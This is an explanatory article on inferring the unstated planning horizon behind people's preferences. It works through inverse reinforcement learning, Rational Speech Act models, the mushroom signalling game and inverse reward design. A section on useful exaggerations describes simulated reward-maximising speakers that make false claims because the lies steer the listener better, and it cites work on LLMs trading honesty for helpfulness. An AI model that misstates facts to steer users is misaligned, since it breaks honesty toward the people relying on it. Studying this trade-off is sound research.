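# Planning Horizons Hidden in Statements of Preference, and Whether a Learner Can Infer Them

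## Three things "horizon" can mean in a statement of preference

People express preferences by giving orders, describing what is good or bad about the options, choosing between two things, giving ratings, or acting while someone watches. All of this is evidence of what they value, and researchers in machine learning have worked since about 2000 on programs that infer values from it. People rarely specify how much of the future a preference covers. "No onions" may be about one sandwich or about every meal from now on. Researchers call this unstated period a *horizon*, but they also use the word for how far ahead a person thinks and for how much they care about later outcomes. A learner that confuses these three meanings will misinterpret people's preferences.

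*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mushroom guide who looks at a patch and tells a tourist, "take the spotted red one". In their game, a mushroom's worth is the sum of the points for its colour and its texture. Spots add 1, green adds 2, blue subtracts 2, and red and a solid texture add nothing. The spotted red mushroom is therefore worth one point, while a spotted green one would be worth three. Suppose the patch held only a spotted red mushroom and a solid red one.

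The tourist, now walking alone, may read the remark too broadly and conclude that the guide thinks well of red mushrooms. Given a solid red and a solid green, that tourist takes the red and scores nothing, when the green was worth two points. Another tourist might make the opposite mistake and apply the remark only to the patch it was about. Given a solid green and a spotted green, this tourist picks at random and gets 2.5 points on average. The tourist could have inferred from the guide's choice between two red mushrooms that spots add value, and taken the spotted green for three points.

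AI assistants that store what their users tell them now make the same two mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep memory between sessions, describes a stored preference as a standing instruction and asks which tasks, tools and time windows it may govern. According to the survey, as of June 2026 the existing tests treated stronger adherence as strictly better, and none gave credit to an agent that rightly declined to apply an old preference. *PairPref* (2026), a test published that September, gives that credit. Each item puts one stored preference and one request into two different settings, and the assistant ought to use the preference in only one of them. A model has to get both cases right, so an assistant that always applies what it remembers fails, as does one that never applies it.

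### From a choice to a guess about values

The formal work takes its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is the situation the agent faces (here, the patch). An *action* is something it can do there, such as picking a particular mushroom. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and a *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. "Take the spotted red one" is part of a policy, while "Spots are worth a point" is part of a reward function and so is still useful in a patch with no spotted red mushroom. This is why researchers want the reward function, even though it captures little of what people mean by "values".

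Ordinarily a programmer writes down the reward function and the program finds a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) goes the other way: the learner watches what someone does and infers the reward function behind it. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, this requires a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how people's actions depend on what they value. The simplest such model has people always doing what is best for them, which is often unrealistic. A common replacement is noisy-rational choice, in which people usually pick the better option and slip more often when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, in its simplest form, like this:

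$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

Here *c* is the option the person chose, *r*(*c*) is its reward, and the sum runs over every option *c′* the person could have chosen. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person more reliably chooses the option with the highest reward. This formula is called softmax, or Boltzmann, choice. A guide who values the spotted red at 1 and the solid red at 0 will point to the spotted one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3. When an action has later consequences, the same formula can use the total reward that follows from it. That total depends on how many later steps the person considers and how much each one counts.

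*Bayesian updating* uses the formula to infer a person's values from their choices. The learner starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward function, multiplies each belief by the probability that a person with those values would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the tourist thinks spots are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. With β at 1, the guide's remark has a probability of 0.73 if spots are good and 0.27 if they are bad, so the tourist's belief that spots are good rises from 50% to 73%. A second remark of the same kind would raise it to 88%.

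The tourist's belief about red does not change, because both mushrooms were red, so the value of red adds equally to both and drops out of the formula. If the tourist assumed that the guide was choosing from all the mushrooms in the wood, the same calculation with a longer list of options would raise the tourist's estimate of red's value. The guide's words are the same in both cases, and only the assumed set of options differs. A learner's guess about the horizon affects the calculation in much the same way.

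Jeon and colleagues showed that many kinds of human behaviour fit this scheme. In a comparison, a person sees two stretches of behaviour and picks one, so the sum in the formula has two terms. In a demonstration, the options are all the courses of action the person could have shown. When someone switches a robot off, the other option was to leave it running. For language, the options are the sentences the speaker could have said, each tied to the robot behaviours that fit it. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody lists the options, the learner may assume the wrong ones and infer the wrong rewards.

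Their opening example leans towards the broad reading. They write that if a person pushes a robot away, the push should change what the robot is doing now and also inform it about the person's preferences more generally. Often it should, but people also push things aside because the kettle is boiling over. A robot that stays out of the kitchen for good after that has mistaken a momentary preference for a lasting one, which was the tourist's first mistake.

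*Misspecification* is a mismatch between how the learner assumes people behave and how they actually behave. Skalse and Abate think nobody will ever eliminate it entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology. A wrong horizon is one kind of misspecification, and it can misrepresent three different things about a person.

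### Reach, foresight and patience

Three people can all have a short horizon in a loose sense, and a helper should still treat them quite differently. One says "let's get pizza tonight". Another says "always buy the cheapest shoes" without having thought about how soon cheap shoes wear out. The third says "pay me today, even if it's less" with both sums written out in front of them.

The pizza remark has a short *speaker horizon*, which is the number of present and future situations that a speaker means a statement to guide, usually written *H*. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, describe *H* = 1 as guided foraging, with the expert standing beside the learner, and a very large *H* as teaching someone to forage without help. Because *H* counts situations rather than time, four mushroom patches in one afternoon make *H* = 4, while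 advice on a single pension decision has *H* = 1 even though the consequences last for decades. The horizon also belongs to the statement more than to the person, who may immediately add "and never put olives on mine", which has a long horizon. Nothing is wrong with the pizza lover's reasoning or wishes. The learner only has to apply the remark to the situations it was meant for, and order something else tomorrow unless told otherwise.

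The trouble with the shoes is *planning depth*, the number of steps ahead that a person looks when forming a preference or choosing an action. Textbooks call this the planning horizon. *Agent Design Space*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, contrasts a dog, which will turn round and run for a reward but plausibly does not work towards anything months away, with people who work hard now for a holiday next year. An agent that looks only one step ahead is called "greedy" or "myopic". Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, describe planning depth as "how much further from my current state am I thinking of", and studied it with phone puzzles in which players traced a path through all the coloured gems on a grid without passing through any point twice. Always moving to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end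 in others.

A player who walks into a dead end did not want to be there, so a learner that treats the move as a preference would misread the player's tastes. In an everyday example from *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022), a driver thinks an upcoming pothole is small and sees its true size too late to avoid it. Nobody would infer that the driver didn't mind the bump. The driver misjudges a consequence, while the puzzle player never considers it, but the lesson for an observer is the same. When someone chooses the cheap shoes, a good helper infers that they presumably want to spend less on shoes and points out what they have missed, rather than recording a fondness for shoes that fall apart. The learner also shouldn't conclude that the person is short-sighted in general, because players in the gem experiment tended to look about as far ahead as each puzzle required.

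The person who wants to be paid today is applying a *discount function*, the weight that a person gives to an outcome according to how far off it is. They haven't overlooked anything. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, state the usual model, in which an option's value is its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. If money next month carries a weight of 0.8, then $110 next month is worth $88 now, and taking $100 today makes sense. The discount is part of what the person values, so the learner should by default respect it and pay today.

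That default has a well-known complication. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) gives the standard example, a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Some people would wait the extra day when both dates are far off, but take the $100 once it is available immediately. A learner designed to respect such a person's patience must first decide which of the two choices reflects it.

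Psychologists measure foresight and patience with different tasks. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, gave 25 strong chess players and 25 psychology students planning puzzles, which have right answers, and three choices between money now and more money later, which only reveal preferences. The chess players solved 98% of the puzzles and the students 72%. The players also chose the later money more often, 49% of the time against 24%. Still, the players took the early money about half the time despite solving nearly every puzzle, which is hard to attribute to an inability to think ahead. The study had few participants and few money questions, so this is slight evidence, but it suggests that skill at planning and willingness to wait are separate.

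The technical literature uses "horizon" less consistently. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate people who look only *h* steps ahead separately from people who discount the future steeply. Yet they describe the *h*-step person as caring equally about everything within *h* steps and not at all about what comes after, which describes what the person cares about rather than how far they can see. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) calls the same sharp cut-off a "constant horizon" and lists it as a discount function. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by contrast, uses a short planning horizon to model limits on computation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "time horizon" in yet another sense, to mean the future moment at which someone judges the outcomes.

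A person who cannot see past step *h* and a person who can, but does not care what happens after it, can behave identically, and the same equation will then predict both. A program that only has to predict what people do next can ignore this difference. But the difference matters a great deal if the program has to help them, because it should warn the person who cannot see ahead and may well leave the other alone.

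Speaker horizon poses a separate problem because the learner may have only a few words from which to infer what someone meant. The phrase "latent speaker horizon" comes from the 2022 work of Sumers and colleagues. "Latent" means that the horizon is unstated and the listener has to infer it. The abstract of their workshop paper *How to Talk so Robots will Learn* connects the idea to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want.

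Even if a learner can recover the horizon from what people say, the values it infers may not hold in situations the speaker never mentioned. A tourist might guess correctly that "take the spotted red one" was about a single patch and still have no idea what a green mushroom is worth.

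## How a speaker's horizon changes what they say

A tourist can work out a guide's horizon from a remark only if guides with different horizons make different remarks. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues therefore started by modelling a helpful guide and calculating what the guide would say to a tourist about to visit one, two or ten patches of mushrooms.

### The Rational Speech Act framework

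Their model adapts the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, which *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most prominent formal account in probabilistic pragmatics. Pragmatics is the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank (2016) trace the framework's central idea to the philosopher Paul Grice, who wanted to treat talking as a kind of purposeful action. People choose words for their expected effect, and a listener who assumes this can infer more than the words literally mean.

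For example, "Alex ate some of the cookies" leaves most listeners thinking that a few are left, although "some" is strictly true even if Alex ate them all. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through this example for a plate of four. Suppose Alex is equally likely to have eaten none, one, two, three or four, and the speaker can only say "none", "some" or "all". A *literal listener*, who goes by conventional meaning alone, hears "some" and rules out zero, which leaves a 25% chance for each of the other numbers. The speaker imagines this listener and favours the word more likely to convey the truth. If Alex ate all four, "all" conveys that with certainty and "some" with only a 25% chance, so Degen's speaker says "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%. A *pragmatic listener* knows that speakers choose this way, and on hearing "some" lowers the chance that Alex ate all four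 from 25% to about 6%, because the speaker would probably have said "all" in that case.

Degen calls the literal listener a "dummy" component. It gives words a fixed starting meaning, and nobody has to believe that such listeners exist. The speaker's choice follows the softmax rule again, with sentences as the options:

$$P(u \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, U(u,\, w)}$$

Here *u* is the sentence, *w* is the true state of the world, and ∝ means "is proportional to". *U* is the *utility* of the sentence, a measure of how well it serves the speaker's purpose. In standard RSA the purpose is to inform, so *U* is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to *w* after hearing the sentence.

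Often a speaker wants to do more than inform the listener. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) imagine a friend about to step into a busy street. A remark about a passing cloud could be just as informative, in this sense, as one about an oncoming car. They propose a speaker who picks the sentence that leads to the best results for the listener, so *U* becomes the reward the listener can expect from acting on what they heard. This speaker still works by changing the listener's beliefs, but cares only about how those beliefs affect what the listener does. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses the same kind of speaker to model answers to "why?" questions, and stresses that the listener's decision problem can be very abstract.

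Older signalling games can't be used to distinguish the two purposes. Only one option in those games has any value, so the most informative sentence is also the most rewarding. When Sumers and colleagues simulated speakers with each purpose there, the speakers behaved identically. The researchers needed a game in which every option has some value.

### The mushroom game

The game they chose is a *contextual bandit*. The agent sees a set of options, takes one, collects the reward and moves on to a new set, which doesn't depend on what it took before. In symbols, the sum that gives a mushroom's reward is

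$$R(a, w) = w \cdot \phi(a)$$

In this formula φ(*a*) records which features mushroom *a* has and *w* lists what each feature is worth, so *w* now stands for the guide's values. The full set of values, which Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a version of the game written as code, spells out, produces nine mushrooms:

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green (+2)** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
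| **Red (0)** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Each patch holds three different mushrooms, so there are 84 possible patches. The tourist picks one mushroom from each patch on the route. The guide and tourist can both see the first patch, but neither knows what the later ones will hold. Only the guide knows what the features are worth, and the guide makes one remark before the tourist starts picking.

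The *present utility* of a remark *u* is the average reward from the tourist's pick in the patch they can both see, *s*:

$$U_{\text{Present}}(u \mid s, w) = \sum_{a \in s} \pi(a \mid u, s)\, R(a, w)$$

Here π(*a* | *u*, *s*) is the tourist's policy, the probability of taking mushroom *a* from that patch after hearing the remark. The guide can't see the later patches, so the *future utility* averages the same quantity over every patch *s′* that might come up, weighted by its probability:

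$$U_{\text{Future}}(u \mid w) = \sum_{s'} P(s')\, U_{\text{Present}}(u \mid s', w)$$

A tourist with horizon *H* visits one patch that the guide can see and *H* − 1 that the guide can't. The average reward per patch is therefore

$$U(u \mid w, s, H) = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{Present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{Future}}$$

At *H* = 1, only the present patch counts. It makes up a quarter of the average at *H* = 4 and a tenth at *H* = 10. Its weight falls only because the average includes more patches. Speakers in this model are not impatient, since they value the tenth mushroom as much as the first.

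The workshop version by Sumers and colleagues, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, uses the total reward instead of the average. Both versions rank the remarks in the same order, but softmax depends on the size of the differences between them, and summing over ten patches makes every difference ten times as large as averaging does. With the same β, the workshop guide is therefore much more consistent at long horizons.

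### Instructions and descriptions

The guide imagines a tourist who takes every remark literally. An *instruction* names one of the nine mushrooms. If that mushroom is in the patch, the literal tourist takes it, and otherwise the tourist picks at random:

$$\pi(a \mid u_{\text{instruction}}, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the named mushroom and is in } s \\ 0 & \text{if the named mushroom is in } s \text{ and } a \text{ is another one} \\ \frac{1}{|s|} & \text{if the named mushroom is not in } s \end{cases}$$

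Here |*s*| is the number of mushrooms in the patch, which is three.

A *description* gives a value to one feature, as in "blue is −2". Six features and five possible values, from −2 to 2, make 30 descriptions. The literal tourist begins by treating all five values as equally likely for every feature, then keeps only the combinations that fit the remark and works out each mushroom's expected reward from those. Features that the guide didn't mention average out at zero. After "blue is −2", then, every blue mushroom looks like −2 and all the others look like 0. The tourist chooses between them by softmax:

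$$\pi(a \mid u_{\text{description}}, s) \propto e^{\beta_L \bar{R}(a,\, u)}$$

where R̄ is that expected reward and β<sub>L</sub> is the tourist's own reliability, which Sumers and colleagues set to 3.

Sumers and colleagues illustrate the difference with advice to a friend waiting to cross the road. "Cross after that car passes!" helps only with this crossing, while "Look both ways!" also helps with the next one.

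### Three remarks about one patch

Suppose the current patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a spotted blue one worth −1, and a striped blue one worth −3. For simplicity, assume the tourist always takes whichever mushroom looks best and picks at random among ties.

"Take the spotted red one" earns 1 now. Spotted red turns up in 28 of the 84 patches, and earns 1 there too. In the other 56 the tourist picks at random from the eight remaining kinds, which average −0.125. The later average is therefore

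$$\frac{28 \times 1 + 56 \times (-0.125)}{84} = 0.25$$

"Blue is −2" also earns 1 now, because only one mushroom in sight isn't blue. Later on it keeps the tourist away from blue in every patch except the one that is entirely blue. The six mushrooms of other colours average 1 and the blue ones average −2, which gives

$$\frac{83 \times 1 + 1 \times (-2)}{84} \approx 0.96$$

"Green is +2" is useless here, since there is nothing green to take, and a random pick from this patch averages −1. But 64 of the 84 patches contain at least one green mushroom. Green ones average 2 and the others average −1, so the later average is

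$$\frac{64 \times 2 + 20 \times (-1)}{84} \approx 1.29$$

Putting these numbers into the formula for *U* gives the average reward per patch at each horizon:

| Remark | Now | Later | *H* = 1 | *H* = 2 | *H* = 4 | *H* = 7 | *H* = 8 | *H* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
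| "Green is +2" | −1 | 1.29 | −1.00 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

The instruction and the blue description tie at *H* = 1. The blue description is ahead from *H* = 2 to *H* = 7, and the green description is ahead from *H* = 8 onward. None of the other 36 remarks beats them. Choosing green over blue loses the tourist 2 points now but gains about 0.32 in each later patch, so it takes seven later patches to make up the loss.

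The tie at *H* = 1 holds only if the tourist never makes a mistake. When β<sub>L</sub> is 3, a tourist who has heard only that blue is bad will occasionally take a blue mushroom, so the description has a value of about 0.99, compared with 1 for the instruction.

The simulated guide in *How to talk so AI will learn* moves through the same stages. At short horizons it uses instructions and descriptions that steer the tourist to the spotted red mushroom. As the horizon grows, it describes blue mushrooms, and at long horizons it describes green ones. Describing green mushrooms beside a patch that has none makes sense only if the guide is planning for the rest of the walk.

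### All 84 patches

Sumers and colleagues repeated the calculation for every possible starting patch and for horizons from 1 to 10, using a nearly optimal guide (β = 10). They compared a guide who could only give instructions with one who could only give descriptions.

At *H* = 1, instructions earned an average of 1.75 points, the theoretical maximum, because a guide can always name the best mushroom in sight. On later patches, the most useful instruction, "take the spotted green one", averages 0.75 points by the arithmetic above, compared with 1.29 for the description "green is +2". Descriptions therefore overtook instructions as the horizon grew, and a guide who could use both ended up using only descriptions. In the workshop simulations, this happened as soon as *H* was greater than 2.

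A guide limited to instructions also stayed biased towards the present patch, even at *H* = 10, while a guide limited to descriptions earned almost as much in later patches as in the present one. The example patch shows why. Naming spotted green means giving up the visible spotted red mushroom, and an instruction-only guide wouldn't gain by doing that until *H* = 6. A guide who can give descriptions can say "blue is −2", which works well in both the present patch and later ones.

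Descriptions did nearly as well as instructions even at *H* = 1. With only three mushrooms to choose from, stating the value of one feature is often enough to identify the best one. In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, which used coloured shapes instead of mushrooms, an optimal speaker using only descriptions averaged 1.67 in the present situation.

This close result depends on the small patches. When Sumers and colleagues put more mushrooms in each patch, the simulated guides used instructions more. An instruction can pick out the best mushroom in a patch of any size, which a single feature value often can't do. With all nine mushrooms in view, "take the spotted green one" earns 3, but "green is +2" leaves the tourist choosing among three green mushrooms that average 2. Larger patches also make an instruction more useful later, because the named mushroom appears in five-ninths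 of patches of five but only a third of patches of three.

There is no fixed horizon at which a sensible speaker switches from instructions to descriptions. Most real choices involve far more than three options, and a diner who wants one particular dish from a long menu will name it. Someone asked what they like in general has more reason to describe their tastes.

### Useful exaggerations

The game allows false descriptions. Linglib gives the example of "spots are +2", which is false but still steers the tourist to the right mushroom when the best one has spots. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward has a reason to say it. If β<sub>L</sub> is 3 and a patch has one spotted mushroom, a tourist who hears that spots are worth 1 takes that mushroom 91% of the time, compared with 99.5% if the guide says 2.

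In the 2021 simulations, the speaker's truthfulness depended on how many options it considered. An optimal reward-maximising speaker that considered only the three options in front of the listener told the truth 49% of the time, and its remarks produced an average reward of 0.71 across all possible situations. When the speaker considered all nine options at once, it always said "green is 2", which is true and produced a reward of 1.28. Sumers and colleagues took this as evidence that considering more possible actions pushes speakers towards honest, general information.

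A speaker with a wider view avoids some false claims, such as "red is +2", because they help in one patch but mislead in many others. However, the speaker's perfect honesty results partly from the scale's upper limit. Green is worth 2, the highest value a speaker can state, so the speaker can't exaggerate it. If the scale ran to 3, this speaker would say "green is 3", because the listener would then choose green more reliably.

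Later models add a separate preference for telling the truth. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, found that people trade truth off against usefulness rather than maximising either alone. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write the trade-off as

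$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{Helpfulness}} + (1 - \lambda)\, U_{\text{Honesty}}$$

where helpfulness is the listener's expected reward and honesty is 1 for a true remark and −1 for a false one. A little honesty goes a long way here. In a patch of three red mushrooms, one of each texture, claiming that spots are worth 2 instead of 1 raises the tourist's expected reward from 0.86 to 0.99. A weight of just over 6% on honesty is enough to make the true remark the better choice. The 2022 speaker model has no such term, so it predicts more exaggeration than one should expect from people.

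### Where real speakers differ

The most consequential simplification in the results above is probably that the patches are independent. What the tourist sees now has no bearing on what comes next, whereas real situations tend to repeat. Someone who orders lunch at the same café every day will face nearly the same menu tomorrow. If each later patch in the example had more than about a 14% chance of being a copy of the present one, and was otherwise drawn at random, "green is +2" would never overtake "blue is −2", however long the walk. If every patch were a copy, "take the spotted red one" would earn a point each time and no description could do better. A speaker with a long horizon may therefore still give instructions.

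The guide can also make only one remark. A real guide could say "take the spotted red one here, and after that look for green", which would earn 1 now and 1.29 per patch later. At *H* = 8 that averages 1.25, while the best single remark averages 1.00. Much of the tension between present and future in this model arises because one short remark has to guide both the current choice and later ones. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) models a speaker who plans a series of alerts under a fixed speaking budget, for a listener whose beliefs change as events unfold. It notes that earlier models of this kind had been tested only on simulated listeners, which never consider whether the speaker has overlooked something.

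The model also assumes that guide and tourist agree perfectly about what the words mean, though on a real walk they might disagree about which mushrooms count as red. The guide in the model is fully informed and wholly cooperative, and assumes that the tourist knows nothing, but an experienced forager wouldn't need to be told to avoid blue mushrooms. The model also ignores the effort of speaking. Goodman and Frank describe versions of RSA that subtract a penalty for effort, and they note that real speakers work under time pressure. A busy guide may point and say "that one" whatever the horizon. Sumers and colleagues ran an experiment with human guides to test whether people follow the model despite these simplifications.

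Finally, nothing the tourist picks affects what is available later. Sumers and colleagues chose a bandit for this reason, to separate learning what is valuable from planning how to get it. They expect tasks with a sequence of dependent steps to need a model of planning as well, and perhaps other kinds of remark, such as descriptions of what leads to what. In the mushroom game, a short horizon can only mean that the guide has few patches in mind, so the model can't represent someone like the buyer of cheap shoes, who had many purchases in mind but didn't look far ahead.

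## How a listener can infer the horizon and the values together

Guides with different horizons tend to make different remarks, so a tourist can infer a guide's horizon from a remark. But the tourist also wants to know what the mushrooms are worth, and has to infer both from the same few words.

A pragmatic listener reasons backwards by Bayesian updating, as in the cookie example. The tourist hears "take the spotted red one" and asks what the features must be worth for a guide to say that beside this patch. With five possible values for each of six features, there are 15,625 candidate answers. If the tourist knows the horizon, the updated belief in each candidate *w* is

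$$L(w \mid s, u, H) \propto S(u \mid w, s, H)\, P(w)$$

Here *P*(*w*) is the tourist's prior belief in *w*, and *S*, which comes from the softmax speaker model, is the probability that a guide with those values and that horizon would make remark *u* beside patch *s*.

*How to talk so your robot will learn* (2022), an earlier version of *How to talk so AI will learn*, uses this known-horizon listener as a theoretical ideal, since real speakers rarely announce their horizon. A listener could instead assume one. If the listener assumes *H* = 1, they treat the remark as evidence only about the guide's preferences among the mushrooms in view. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues prove that if a one-patch guide can only name mushrooms in the patch, hearing an instruction teaches the tourist exactly as much as watching the guide pick. A listener who assumes a long horizon expects the remark to hold widely,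 which is risky if the guide meant it narrowly.

A *latent-horizon listener* treats *H* as one more unknown:

$$L(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_H S(u \mid w, s, H)\, P(H)\, P(w)$$

*P*(*H*) is the tourist's belief about the horizon before hearing the remark. For each *w*, the tourist works out how well it explains the remark at every horizon. The tourist then adds up the results, giving more weight to likelier horizons, and so never has to settle on one.

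### Inferring the horizon alone

Suppose for now that the tourist knows what every mushroom is worth, but not whether the guide is considering one patch or four. The patch again has a spotted red mushroom and two blue ones. The guide can say either "take the spotted red one" or "blue is −2".

At *H* = 1, both remarks earn 1 point, so the guide is equally likely to choose either. At *H* = 4, the instruction averages 0.44 points per patch and the description 0.97. With the softmax parameter β at 3, the guide gives the description with probability

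$$\frac{e^{3 \times 0.97}}{e^{3 \times 0.97} + e^{3 \times 0.44}} \approx 0.83$$

If the tourist starts out thinking the two horizons equally likely, Bayesian updating gives:

| Remark | Probability if *H* = 1 | Probability if *H* = 4 | Updated belief that *H* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

The instruction is stronger evidence about the guide's horizon than a description would be. A guide thinking of four patches seldom gives it, while a guide thinking of one patch is as likely to describe as to instruct.

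Neither remark helps the tourist much in telling a horizon of four patches from one of ten. The probability of the description is 0.83 at *H* = 4 and 0.87 at *H* = 10, and it stays below 0.90 however long the walk. This does little harm, because guides with either horizon care mostly about the later patches and so mean much the same thing. The tourist mainly needs to know whether the remark was about the current patch alone.

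### When the values are unknown too

Now suppose the tourist doesn't know which colour is valuable. Either green is worth 2 and red nothing, as in the real game, or it is the other way round, and the tourist thinks both equally likely. The guide may have one patch or ten in mind, again with equal chances. The patch is the same as before, with no green mushroom in it. The guide can name the spotted red or the spotted green mushroom, or say "green is +2" or "red is +2". The speaker model then gives these probabilities for "take the spotted red one":

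| | *H* = 1 | *H* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Green is the valuable colour | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Red is the valuable colour | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The spotted red mushroom is the best one in view whichever colour is valuable, so a tourist who assumes *H* = 1 stays at 50% on whether red is the better colour. A guide with ten patches in mind is more than twice as likely to name that mushroom if red is valuable everywhere, so a tourist who assumes *H* = 10 becomes 70% confident in red. A latent-horizon tourist adds up each row and arrives at 54%. This is close to the one-patch answer because the guide gave an instruction, and a guide with ten patches in mind would probably have described a colour instead. The tourist's belief that the guide has only one patch in mind therefore rises from 50% to 79%.

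The tourist's beliefs about horizon and values now depend on each other. If the tourist tries both colours and finds that green is the valuable one, the chance that the guide meant only one patch rises to 86%, because it would have been odd to recommend a red mushroom for the whole walk. If red turns out to be valuable, the chance falls to 73%. Later experience can therefore change how the tourist interprets an earlier remark, unless the tourist fixed the horizon at the start.

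A listener can also learn about features the guide didn't mention. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a latent-horizon listener who heard "green is +2" concluded that no texture was likely to be worth as much as +2 or as little as −2. Presumably the guide would have been more likely to mention a texture that mattered that much.

### Assuming the wrong horizon

Suppose that green is the valuable colour and the guide was thinking only of the first patch. The tourist next has to choose between a solid red mushroom, worth 0 points, and a solid green one, worth 2. If the tourist also chooses by softmax with a parameter of 3, one who assumed a horizon of ten patches takes the red mushroom 92% of the time and averages 0.17 points, while one who left the horizon open takes it 62% of the time and averages 0.75. The remark doesn't help a literal tourist with this choice, so they pick at random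 and average 1.

Leaving the horizon open reduces the damage here but doesn't eliminate it. However, this choice is unusually unfavorable to pragmatic listeners. In the full game, a pragmatic tourist could also infer from the guide's remark that red is probably better than blue, which a literal tourist never does, so a fair comparison has to cover every patch.

Sumers and colleagues made that comparison in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. They simulated a guide with *H* = 1 and a tourist who assumed a horizon from 1 to 10, and measured *future reward*, the tourist's average reward over all 84 patches. Pragmatic inference was particularly useful with short-horizon guides when the tourist knew the horizon, since these guides weren't trying to give general information. But a tourist who assumed too long a horizon overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener.

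They also tested a latent-horizon tourist who initially considered horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 equally likely. This tourist avoided the loss and reliably did better than a literal one, but inferred more cautiously and so benefited less from a remark than a tourist who knew the horizon. The colour example has the same trade-off. If the guide had been thinking of ten patches, the right level of confidence in red would have been 70%, but the latent-horizon tourist would have stopped at 54%.

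The workshop simulation may exaggerate the harm done by assuming the wrong horizon. It set β at 10 and used total reward over the walk, so a tourist who assumed ten patches believed that even small differences in average reward almost certainly determined the guide's choice of words, and drew strong conclusions from a single remark. With a lower β and average instead of total reward, the same mistake would probably do less harm.

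### Inverse reward design

The listener in these simulations extends an idea that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which considers engineers who write a reward function as numbers. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward function that works well there. If the robot then comes across lava, which Alice never considered, it may drive straight into it by taking her numbers literally.

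Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot treat the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the setting she designed it for. There was no lava in that setting, so any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour. Alice's failure to include one is therefore no evidence that lava is safe. Their model of the designer is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, w^{*\top} \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M \,\right]\right)$$

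*w̃* is the reward function Alice wrote, *w\** is what she really values, and *M̃* is the setting she had in mind. The expression inside the brackets is the true value of the route ξ that the robot would take in *M̃* if it followed *w̃*. The better the behaviour a reward function produces in *M̃*, the more likely Alice is to write it. This is the same model as the *H* = 1 speaker, with a reward function in place of a remark and a training map in place of a mushroom patch. The robot infers *w\** by applying Bayes' rule to this model.

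Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot sampled several reward functions that fitted Alice's design and planned for the worst case among them. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed her numbers literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no separate label for lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The other robot's inference was harder because the classifier's labels weren't a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

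A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. A tourist could likewise ask, "Just here, or everywhere?"

Alice's robot knows which setting she had in mind, while the tourist has to infer how many patches the guide was considering. But inferring *H* wouldn't solve Alice's original problem, because she might have had ten thousand trips across lawns in mind and still have forgotten about lava. In the mushroom game, a longer horizon only adds patches of a kind the guide already knows about, so it can't represent a kind of situation the guide never imagined.

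### When the person may not be teaching

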